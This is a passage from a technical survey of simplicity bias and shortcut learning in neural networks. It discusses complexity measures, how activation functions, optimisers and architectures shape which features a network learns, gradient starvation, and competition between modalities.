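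The theorem also requires a gap between the classes of at least 2 on the linear feature and at most 1 on any other feature. The linear feature is therefore more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, as well as simpler. A second theorem, for networks whose weights hardly change during training, requires a linear gap of at least 14. These proofs don't separate the effect of simplicity from that of scale. Shah and colleagues' experiments with equal gaps are better evidence for the effect of simplicity, and they report that their own theorem holds even when the linear gap is much smaller than the others.

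In tests on real images, Morwani and colleagues passed each image through a ResNet-50 already trained on a large image collection, which turned it into 2,048 numbers, and trained a small network on them. For Waterbirds, they found three directions in the space of these numbers that largely determined the small network's answer. Its accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5% when they replaced everything outside those directions with values from another image. For a two-class set of everyday photographs, keeping just one direction reduced accuracy only from 93.1% to 89.9%. Other networks could still classify well using only the discarded directions.

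This shows that the small networks used little of the available information, but they may still have relied on complex properties of the photographs. The pretrained network had already done most of the image processing, and a single direction in its output could represent the shape of a bird, which is complex in terms of pixels.

Tsoy and Konstantinov removed the requirement that some feature have a straight boundary. They studied two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Early in training, the growth of a hidden unit with incoming weights $v$ depends on

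$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi(v, x_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\phi(v, x_i)$ is the unit's response to example $x_i$. $G$ measures how well the unit's responses line up with the labels. The units that grow fastest point in the directions where $G$ is most strongly positive or negative. Since $G$ does not depend on the number of units, a wider network does not learn more directions.

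In Tsoy and Konstantinov's main example, positive data points cluster at opposite ends of one axis and negative points at opposite ends of another. $G$ has four extreme directions, one for each cluster. When they trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on data of this kind, almost all the units ended up pointing in one of these four directions. To prove their result about the end of training, they assume that a network with only four units converges to a balanced solution, and their simulations support this assumption.

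In this theorem, "simple" means the network uses few directions. The four directions in the example are all necessary and equally simple, so the theorem does not show a preference for an easier feature over a harder one.

### Visual features that are equally predictive

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which of several visual features a network uses when all of them are available. They named their method after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. In their training images, every feature predicts the label perfectly. For example, all the images in one class might be small red triangles. The test images mix the features, so an image could have the colour of one class, the shape of a second and the size of a third. The network's answer indicates which feature it used.

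The first experiment used DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, with three classes and four features: colour, size, shape and orientation. A fully connected network and a vision transformer classified the test images almost entirely by colour. Their accuracy was 33.3% when measured against any other feature, as expected if they used colour alone. ResNet20, a small convolutional network, also favoured colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable over ten random starting points.

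Scimeca and colleagues then estimated each feature's complexity independently of this competition. They trained ResNet20 networks of various widths to classify images by one feature and recorded the smallest network that misclassified fewer than 1% of the training images.

| Feature | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

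This is the same order as ResNet20's preferences. Four features can be ranked in 24 ways, so an exact match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result is suggestive, but it comes from four features in one artificial data set.

The researchers attribute the preference to the prior described by Valle Pérez and colleagues, under which simple functions occupy more of the parameter space. To test this, they took networks that already relied on a particular feature, disturbed the weights by various amounts, and trained them again. Networks that relied on colour kept doing so after large disturbances, while the others tended to switch to colour. But by this measure shape ranked ahead of size, the reverse of their order in the main experiment. The test also covers only the parameter space near particular solutions, not the total volume that each feature's solutions occupy.

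The preferences were weaker in photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks tended to favour ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no single feature dominated. These three features together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images, so the networks probably also used something the researchers had not labelled. Scimeca and colleagues did not estimate the complexity of the facial features. They warn that a network can come to rely on ethnicity even when a less sensitive feature would work equally well.

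### Are the data too artificial?

The main criticism in the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Shah and colleagues was that most of the data were artificial. One reviewer accepted the results on these data but objected to the claim that simplicity bias "explains" failures elsewhere, and lowered the paper's score when the authors' reply did not resolve this. Two others were more enthusiastic, and one of them thought the effect was very unlikely to come from a particular design choice, given the range of networks and optimisers tested.

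The fourth reviewer argued that one can always construct a data set on which a given bias does harm. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner is best on every possible problem. The existence of such a data set is therefore unsurprising. But the experiments also measured how strong the bias is, and few people would have predicted that networks would ignore 249 perfect features. The experiments cannot show how often natural data have a similar structure.

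Later studies with stacked images support the claim that difficulty matters. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) paired the same core feature with either an easier or a harder spurious one. Networks trained with the harder spurious feature classified by the core feature and scored above 98% when the spurious half of the image was blanked out. Networks trained with the easier one scored about 50% on the same test. Predictivity cannot explain the difference, because both spurious features were perfectly correlated with the label.

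Networks do not always neglect the complex feature completely. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined digits with four kinds of photograph so that the digit narrowed the label to two classes and the photograph determined which. The digit 1, for instance, always appeared with an automobile or a cat. The trained networks used both the digit and the photograph. When Du paired the digit 1 with a photograph of a dog, the networks answered "cat" 99% of the time. They had learned to tell animals from vehicles in the photographs, which the training task required, but not cats from dogs, which they could distinguish by the digit.

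This contrasts with the noisy linear feature, where the networks did not learn the complex features, even though they also needed them for full accuracy. One difference is that a network using only the digit would misclassify half of Du's examples, compared with 5% for one using only the linear feature. Another is that Du's networks had to learn only a coarse distinction in the photographs. Du adds that such extreme patterns may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

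*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports an image version of the noisy experiment, in which the digit agreed with the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. Networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, learned the photograph better than those trained with SGD. Switching to Adam had made no difference on Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, so the choice of optimiser may matter more for images or when the simple feature predicts the label imperfectly.

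### A network can represent a feature without relying on it

Randomisation shows which features determine a network's predictions, but a network can also represent features that do not affect them. To find such features, researchers freeze the earlier layers and train a new final layer on images where the simple feature no longer predicts the label. If the new layer can classify by the complex feature, the frozen layers must represent it.

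*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* retrained the last layer of networks trained on stacked images and found information about the complex half even in networks that had relied entirely on the simple half. The new layer recovered the complex feature with high accuracy if the simple feature did not perfectly predict the label in training, or if the two halves differed less in difficulty than MNIST and CIFAR do. The paper concludes that networks can be made to suppress predictive features, but that in many practical cases they learn these features well and rely on others instead.

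When the digit predicts the label perfectly and the photograph is hard to classify, the network's features lack much of the information about the photograph. Du's networks scored 49% on images that paired digits and photographs at random, and 68% after the last layer was retrained. A network trained on photographs alone scored 88%. Tsoy and Konstantinov paired each of the ten digits with one of the ten CIFAR classes. With a new final layer, their network identified the photographs with at most about 45% accuracy, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on photographs.

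They also found that when they penalised large weights in the new layer, this accuracy fell by about eight points between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data. Without the penalty it did not fall, but the new layer needed weights about 50 times as large. The network still contained the information about the photograph, but the signal was very weak relative to that for the digit. Shah and colleagues' term "invariance" to the complex feature therefore describes the network's output and not necessarily its internal state.

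A method that makes networks learn more in these experiments may not help much elsewhere. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a modified form of gradient descent to make networks learn more from the CIFAR half of the images. In a more practical test of image classification under changed conditions, groups of networks trained this way did no better than groups that differed only in their random starting points.

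*Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls MNIST-CIFAR the standard test of simplicity bias. But one of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked why MNIST should be considered less complex than CIFAR, beyond the fact that it seems so. The reviewer also pointed out that Shah and colleagues could count linear pieces only because they had built the features themselves. Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts can be used to measure the complexity of features in ordinary images, but the counts depend on which network is used.

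## Whether simplicity belongs to the data or to the learner

Before training any networks, Shah and colleagues knew how many thresholds each of their features needed, which makes simplicity look like a property of the data. But researchers attribute the bias to the learner, and a different learner might find a feature with six thresholds as easy to learn as a feature with one.

### Every measure needs a language

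Counting thresholds assumes that a classifier consists of straight pieces. If a 7-slab feature $x$ has seven equally wide bands, such a classifier needs six thresholds to separate the classes, but the sign of $\cos(10x)$ also separates them perfectly. The sign of $\sin(x)$ does the same for the linear feature. The slab is therefore much more complex than the linear feature if we count thresholds, but equally complex if we count waves. Counting a wave's frequency as part of its complexity would restore the difference, but that is a further choice about the measure.

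The same is true of sensitivity, a common measure for functions of bits. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, define it as

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_x\left[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\right],$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The parity of seven bits (whether the number of ones is odd) changes with every flip, so its sensitivity is 7. If we recode the inputs so that one of the new bits is the parity of the old ones, the same function has a sensitivity of 1.

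Every complexity measure presupposes a reference language like this, meaning a set of building blocks and a rule for what each one costs.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Kolmogorov complexity comes closest to removing the dependence on a language. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently obtained the main result, the invariance theorem, in the 1960s, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008). Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a universal machine $U$, which can simulate any other machine. For two suitable universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

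$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for all } x.$$

To prove this, take the shortest program for $x$ on $V$ and put a simulator of $V$ in front of it. The combined program outputs $x$ on $U$, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the simulator. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where the constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other.

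The constant does not depend on $x$, so it hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

A constant of hundreds of bits is large for a small problem. For a function on strings of seven bits, a program that prints the 128 outputs needs little more than 128 bits. If the constant is 200, the theorem allows two languages to rank these functions in opposite orders. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that every sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$, a change of 100 bits in $K(f)$ would alter a function's relative probability by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Using compression to estimate complexity does not avoid the problem, since *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of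 Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that compression approximates Kolmogorov complexity less accurately on short strings.

The rules for Shah and colleagues' features also have short descriptions. At 16 bits per number, a 7-slab rule in 50 dimensions takes 896 bits and a linear rule takes 816. The 80-bit difference is smaller than the differences Kolmogorov expected between languages, so the theorem cannot establish that the linear rule is simpler.

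The theorem also applies only to languages that can express any program, which a list of thresholds cannot do. The number of thresholds grows in proportion to the number of bands $k$, but a formula that uses a wave only has to specify the frequency, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. The difference in length between the two descriptions therefore grows with $k$ and is not bounded by any constant.

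### Simple by a fixed measure, or easy for a learner

A fixed measure of simplicity scores a function without training anything. A function is easy for a particular learner if that learner finds it quickly, from few examples or with a small network. Paren lists definitions of both kinds. Some authors count linear pieces or look for low frequencies. Others call a feature simple if a model with few parameters can learn it, or if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained convolutional network.

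The second kind of definition risks being circular. If "simple" means "easy for this network", the claim that networks prefer simple features may only mean that networks learn what is easy for them to learn.

We can avoid this by measuring how easy a feature is to learn in a separate experiment. Scimeca and colleagues compared their parameter counts for single visual features with the feature the network used when all of them were present. The two might not have matched, because a network need not use the feature that is easiest to learn alone when others are available. But a match doesn't explain why the feature is easy to learn, and difficulty rankings can vary between models. We can also measure code length relative to a stated learner, which makes the dependence on the learner explicit.

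With a fixed measure of complexity, researchers can test the bias more directly by keeping the data the same, changing the learner and seeing whether the complexity of the learned function changes. If the data alone determined which function a network learned, the complexity would stay the same.

### The same data with a different activation function

Teney and colleagues ran this test by changing the activation function. They defined each candidate function by about 50 points, typically spread between $-5$ and $5$ and joined by straight lines, so that it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to reduce the error on validation data. Each round used new starting weights and a different split of the data, so that the final activation function would also work in later training runs.

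They did not reward simplicity or complexity in this search. Afterwards, they measured the complexity of the trained networks by total variation:

$$TV(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\int_{x_1}^{x_2}|f'(x)|\,dx.$$

This means moving in a straight line from one training example to another, adding up every rise and fall in the output, and averaging the totals over many pairs. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again scores 3.

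For image classification, the search for an activation function began from two starting points. Starting from a ReLU, it led to a smooth variant much like the widely used GELU. Starting from a function that is zero everywhere, it led to wavelets, which look like short bursts of a wave. Neither improved much on the ReLU, so a very different activation function suits these images about as well as the usual one.

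Next, they used the same images for a regression task. The network had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, and the researchers rounded its answer to the nearest class. ReLU networks were less accurate at this than at classification, and the learned activation functions now helped considerably. Networks with higher total variation also tended to be more accurate, unlike in classification. Since the images and classes were the same, the complexity a task requires must depend partly on the form of the output. But on photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy even at the same total variation, so complexity does not explain the whole improvement.

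In tabular data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 tabular classification tasks, plain ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no splits. Learned activation functions closed the gap. Networks with a separate learned function for each input column did best among the networks and sometimes beat the trees. The most accurate networks had low complexity on some tables and high complexity on others.

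The differences were largest on algorithmic tasks, where networks often show grokking, meaning they fit the training examples early but succeed on new ones only after much more training. On addition modulo 27, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 27, a network with a learned activation function converged about ten times faster than a ReLU network. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, one shared activation function reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. However, some of the networks with learned functions later overfitted, while ReLU networks that generalised stayed accurate.

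The activation functions learned for modular addition looked like sine waves. As with the slabs, the rule repeats at regular intervals, so a network built from waves can probably express it compactly. The rule is easy for this learner even though its total variation, a fixed measure of complexity, is high.

Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. They randomly perturbed the weights of networks trained on one of the tables, and perturbing the most accurate network produced much more complex functions than perturbing a ReLU network. The evidence that architecture can change the bias is strong. It includes the collage experiments, where changing the activation function could steer a network towards either the digit or the photograph. But none of these experiments changed the optimiser, so they cannot rule out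 that it also contributes.

### Networks before training

Studying untrained networks removes the optimiser altogether. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, gave networks random weights, computed their outputs over a grid of two-dimensional inputs and split the resulting pattern into waves. If $\tilde f(k)$ is the size of the component with frequency $k$, the complexity is the average frequency

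$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}.$$

A function with a component of size 0.9 at frequency 1 and one of size 0.1 at frequency 11 scores 2. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and the other on Lempel-Ziv compression, correlated closely with this one, so the results are unlikely to be an artefact of describing functions with waves.

Random ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or weight size. Multiplying all the weights and offsets in a ReLU layer by the same positive number only rescales its output, which helps explain why larger weights do not add complexity. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions computed much more complex functions as their weights or depth increased. Mingard and colleagues used this property of tanh networks to weaken the simplicity bias.

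Other parts of the architecture also mattered:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size.
- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at every depth.
- Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity.
- The width of the network had no effect.

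*Neural Redshift* also describes a network whose random weights gave every frequency equal importance, and its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but it was practically useless because it had no preference among frequencies. A neural network can therefore lack a simplicity bias, and the bias in ordinary networks depends on particular components. The paper reports a strong correlation between a network's complexity before and after training, although one cannot tell from an untrained network how much a different optimiser would change the result.

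### The same network with a different optimiser

An ordinary gradient step moves the weights furthest in the directions where the gradient is largest. Muon moves them by more equal amounts across directions. If the update matrix (the gradient combined with earlier ones) has the singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes every singular value close to 1.

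A simplified version of Muon changes the order of learning in the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues. Under gradient descent, the time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is roughly proportional to $1/s$. Under simplified Muon, the two weights for every mode grow at the same constant rate, so their product grows with the square of time and reaches $s$ after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. With modes of strength 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger mode up to four times as fast as the weaker one, while simplified Muon learns the weaker mode in half the time it takes to learn the stronger one.

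Dragutinović and colleagues found related differences in the network that could classify an image by its digit or by one pixel. When the two features disagreed, the network ended up following the digit more often if trained with SGD and the pixel more often if trained with Muon. The architecture and training images were the same, so the optimiser changed which feature dominated. The data also mattered, because when the pixel was dim in training, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, but when it was bright enough, Muon reached the higher accuracy.

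This experiment measured reliance but not complexity, so the researchers used a second task to measure both. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a shared middle layer. Each kind of input encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network had to map each number to the same vector regardless of the encoding. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD gave the right answers on the other 35. Its middle layer had a rank of about four, matching the four numbers, while the middle layer trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

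A small transformer gave a similar result. It was trained to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ and $-3$. With SGD, it could also count in steps of $-2$ almost as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did this poorly.

Adam also weakens the bias towards simple functions, at least in two-layer ReLU networks. *The Rich and the Simple* analyses data with one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. The best boundary is bent, but the paper proves that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which makes the learned boundary straight. A simplified Adam takes steps of equal size in both coordinates, so some units keep using the vertical coordinate and the boundary bends. With 5,000 examples of such data, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher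 than gradient descent's.

The difference was much larger when the researchers added a coloured patch to images of digits and reversed the colours at test time. They also trained a linear classifier on the task and used how often each network agreed with it on the test images as a fixed measure of simplicity.

| Optimiser | Accuracy with reversed patches | Agreement with the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
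| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

Adam also gave better accuracy on the worst group in four standard data sets, including Waterbirds. The paper does not recommend Adam for every purpose, since a bias towards simple functions can improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon in the digit-and-pixel task.

### The same functions with a different architecture

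Researchers can use functions of bits to compare architectures with a fixed measure. In Paren's experiments, a feature is a string of $d$ bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden half of them. The length $d$ sets how available the feature is. Flipping the label in a fraction $1-\alpha$ of examples gives the feature a predictivity of $\alpha$.

Longer strings were harder for both the multilayer perceptron and the transformer, but more data affected the two differently. With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, both reliably learned a noiseless 16-bit feature. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the perceptron learned a 22-bit feature, while the transformer was no better than chance on an 18-bit one. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on the 18-bit feature, first with 10,000 steps and then with 1.25 steps per training example.

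| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples and a fixed number of steps, the transformer failed to fit the training set. With ten times as many steps, it learned the feature perfectly. So slow optimisation explains at least part of the apparent preference for shorter parities.

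When Paren added noise to the labels, the transformer was less sensitive to it than the perceptron, which tended to memorise the noise. In another test, five short features each had a predictivity of 0.6, while a sixth feature predicted the label perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to use the sixth feature once it reached 10 bits. When every batch contained new examples, the perceptron improved, but the transformer often did worse.

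Paren attributes these differences to a stronger simplicity bias in the transformer. The features were the same for both networks, so the differences must come from the learners. They don't necessarily come from the architecture, because the networks also differed in size and training settings.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and found that transformers favour functions with lower sensitivity, both with random weights and after training. Peters and colleagues later tested whether this bias could stop a transformer from learning the right function. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped each input bit with probability $p$ before training.

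Noise of this kind makes the best available answer simpler, whatever the learner. A random function of $n$ bits has an average sensitivity of $n/2$. For large $n$, a formula that Peters and colleagues proved for the best predictor from noisy inputs simplifies to an average sensitivity of about

$$\frac{2n}{\pi}\arctan(1-2p),$$

which is $0.43n$ when $p = 0.1$ and $0.24n$ when $p = 0.3$. When a transformer trained on such data learns too simple a function, the data may therefore be responsible. Across 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but generally failed to learn the original function.

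To isolate the learner's contribution, Peters and colleagues chose a target function that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as a much less sensitive alternative. The transformers moved towards the alternative. The LSTMs also missed the target, but because they memorised training examples. When the researchers penalised low sensitivity during training, transformers could learn the target from the same data. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity had stopped them from learning it, though the penalty worked only within a narrow range of strengths and failed when the simpler alternative was much more accurate.

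The training objective can also make a learned function simpler. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained transformers to classify particle jets, with and without a penalty for changing the answer when a jet is viewed from a different frame of reference. Accuracy was about 94% either way, but a smaller network could imitate the transformers trained with the penalty more closely than those trained without it.

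### How much each part of the learner contributes

We can't say what percentage of the bias comes from each source, because these studies used different tasks and different measures of complexity. The architecture and the initial weights are most likely its main source. They can produce a strong preference for simple functions before any training, and changing the activation function can remove that preference. Pakman and colleagues' experiments with small image classifiers also support this view, since randomly sampling weights gave most of the accuracy on the largest training sets.

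The optimiser has a smaller effect in those experiments but can be decisive when several features compete. Replacing SGD with Adam or Muon changed which feature a network relied on, with the architecture and data unchanged, so claims that the bias comes from architecture alone are too strong.

The data determine which functions fit and how strongly each feature stands out. A fixed measure of simplicity can rank those functions without reference to a learner, but we cannot predict from that ranking which one a network will learn.

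## Why learning one sufficient feature slows the learning of others

Shah and colleagues' networks failed to learn the slab features when a noisy linear feature was present. This is an example of crowding out, in which learning one strategy prevents or delays learning another that would improve accuracy or robustness. It can happen even when every feature is reliable, because of how training computes its updates.

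### How confidence shrinks the training signal

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ and the network's output is $f(x)$, the loss on one example is

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = y f(x).$$

The score $m$ is positive when the answer is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. Gradient descent changes a parameter $\theta$ in proportion to

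$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The first factor is the same for every parameter. It is 0.5 when $m = 0$, 0.12 when $m = 2$ and 0.007 when $m = 5$, regardless of which feature produced the score. Once a network uses the water background to classify a photograph of a waterbird confidently, that photograph has almost no further effect on the parameters that could detect the bird. Photographs with mismatched backgrounds still have a large effect, but the Waterbirds training set contains few of them.

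Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops when the network gives every example in the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of belonging to it. For a network with one hidden layer and suitable initial weights, they proved that an example containing only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

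$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\log((1-\delta)/\delta)}}.$$

If a tenth of the examples contain the second feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the limit is 72%. If only one example in 100 contains it, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. This result depends on how common the features are, not how simple they are.

In one experiment, researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a network to tell them apart. The network classified new photographs perfectly when they were altered in the same way, but its accuracy on unaltered ones was 43.2%. The researchers concluded that brightness had hindered the learning of features such as whiskers and body shape because it appeared more often. The experiment shows that the network relied on brightness, but brightness is also a very simple feature, so frequency may not be the reason.

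Other losses can have a similar effect. With squared error, the update is proportional to the difference between the target and the output, so it falls to zero once one feature fully accounts for the label. With the hinge loss, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues also analysed, learning from an example stops when the output reaches a fixed threshold. With cross-entropy, the update shrinks but never reaches zero.

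### A calculation with two features

As an illustration, suppose that two features predict the label perfectly but one is three times as large, so every input is $x = (3y, y)$. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ has the score $m = 3w_1 + w_2$. If $g$ stands for the shrinking factor $1/(1+e^m)$, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 3g, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = g.$$

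If both weights start at zero, the first is always three times the second. When the first reaches 3, the second is 1.

Now let each weight be the square of a parameter, $w_i = u_i^2$, and train the parameters $u_i$. The model's output is still a linear function of the input, but the weights now follow

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 12\,w_1 g, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 4\,w_2 g.$$

Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead compounds. If both weights start at 0.001, they satisfy

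$$\frac{w_2}{0.001} = \left(\frac{w_1}{0.001}\right)^{1/3}.$$

When the first weight reaches 3, it has grown 3,000-fold. The second has grown only about 14-fold, to 0.014, so the first is about 200 times as large. For the second weight to reach 1, the first would have to reach a million, and $g$ would be practically zero long before that.

We can also remove the larger feature and see how quickly the model learns the smaller one. The last column gives the second weight at the time it would have reached 1 without the larger feature.

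| Model | Second weight when the first reaches 3 | Time for the second to reach 1 alone | Second weight at that time with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2.7 | 0.32 |
| Squared parameters | 0.014 | 3.8 | 0.012 |

The larger feature slows the learning of the smaller one in both models. The effect is mild without squared parameters, but with them the model learns almost only the larger feature. The two features differ only in scale, so one feature can crowd out another even when both are equally simple.

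The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the same tendency in diagonal networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. These networks favour solutions that use few inputs. Fully connected linear networks also multiply weights, but they tend towards the same solution as a plain linear model, which in this example has the ratio 3 to 1. Near-exclusion therefore depends on how the network connects its weights, not only on whether it multiplies them.

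### The theory of gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a formal definition. They studied very wide networks in the NTK approximation, where the outputs on the training set are a linear function of the parameters, $\hat{y} = \Phi\theta$. If $Y$ is the diagonal matrix of labels, the singular value decomposition

$$Y\Phi = USV^\top$$

defines the features. Each column of $V$ is a feature, the matching entry $s_j$ of $S$ is its strength, and the matching column of $U$ gives its weight in each training example. The network's responses to the features are $z = U^\top Y\hat{y}$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the network's response to $j$ at the end of training:

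$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0.$$

A proof shows that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one if the two overlap slightly in the training examples. It covers two-class problems with weight decay and uses an approximation to the training equations.

In this theory, a feature is a direction in the network's parameter space, and it need not correspond to a property such as colour or shape. In the calculation above, the two inputs always occur in the ratio 3 to 1, so the theory would count them as one feature. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. The theory therefore explains how a dominant feature can hold back the learning of a weaker one, but not why the dominant feature became dominant.

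In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. After the shift, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. The network had enough capacity to learn one, since it had done so before the shift.

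*Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks* proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$. The penalty discourages extreme confidence and, in the paper's equations, removes the term that links the features. With it, the network learned a curved boundary even on the shifted points.

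The researchers also tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where the network must tell low digits from high ones. The digit's colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour, but the network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned shape.

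On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers chose the settings for Colored MNIST using the test conditions, and for CelebA they tuned four settings separately. These results show that the penalty can change which features a network learns, but they are weaker evidence for the theory, because limiting confidence could help in other ways.

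Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the weaker features protects a network from overfitting if the dominant ones remain reliable.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes earlier studies as having established that complex targets compete with simpler shortcuts. Much of the evidence that reliable features also compete with each other comes from networks that receive two kinds of input, or modalities, such as video and sound.

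### Competition between two kinds of input

Adding a second modality gives a network more information but can make it less accurate. *Modality Competition* (2022) analyses why the best network trained on one modality often outperforms a network trained on both. It proves that a network trained on only one modality focuses on learning that modality's features, because no other modality's features compete with them.

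*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) gives a simplified example with two modalities that have three features each. Separate networks trained on each modality learn all six features between them, while joint training learns only three because those three are enough to fit the training data.

The dominant modality need not be the simpler or more useful one. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) reports that many networks relied on one input and ignored the other, even on data sets where the two inputs were identical copies. In a small example in *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), the network learned one modality first even though learning the other reduced the loss more.

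*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in networks that combined images with other data. When the weaker visual modality had its own path through the network, its gradient rose sharply at first, then faded as the dominant modality reduced the shared error. Adding a separate training objective for each modality sustained the visual gradient. This is close to a direct observation of the mechanism, though it comes from one type of network and one data set.

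### When an easy group crowds out a harder one

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* tests whether networks learn an easy group of examples at the expense of a harder one. The two groups, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, have equal numbers of examples, and in the main experiments the group gives no information about the label. Bell and Sagun first trained a separate network on each group and measured the difference in test accuracy, $\tilde{d}$. They then trained one network on both groups and measured the difference again, $d$. The amplification factor is

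$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}.$$

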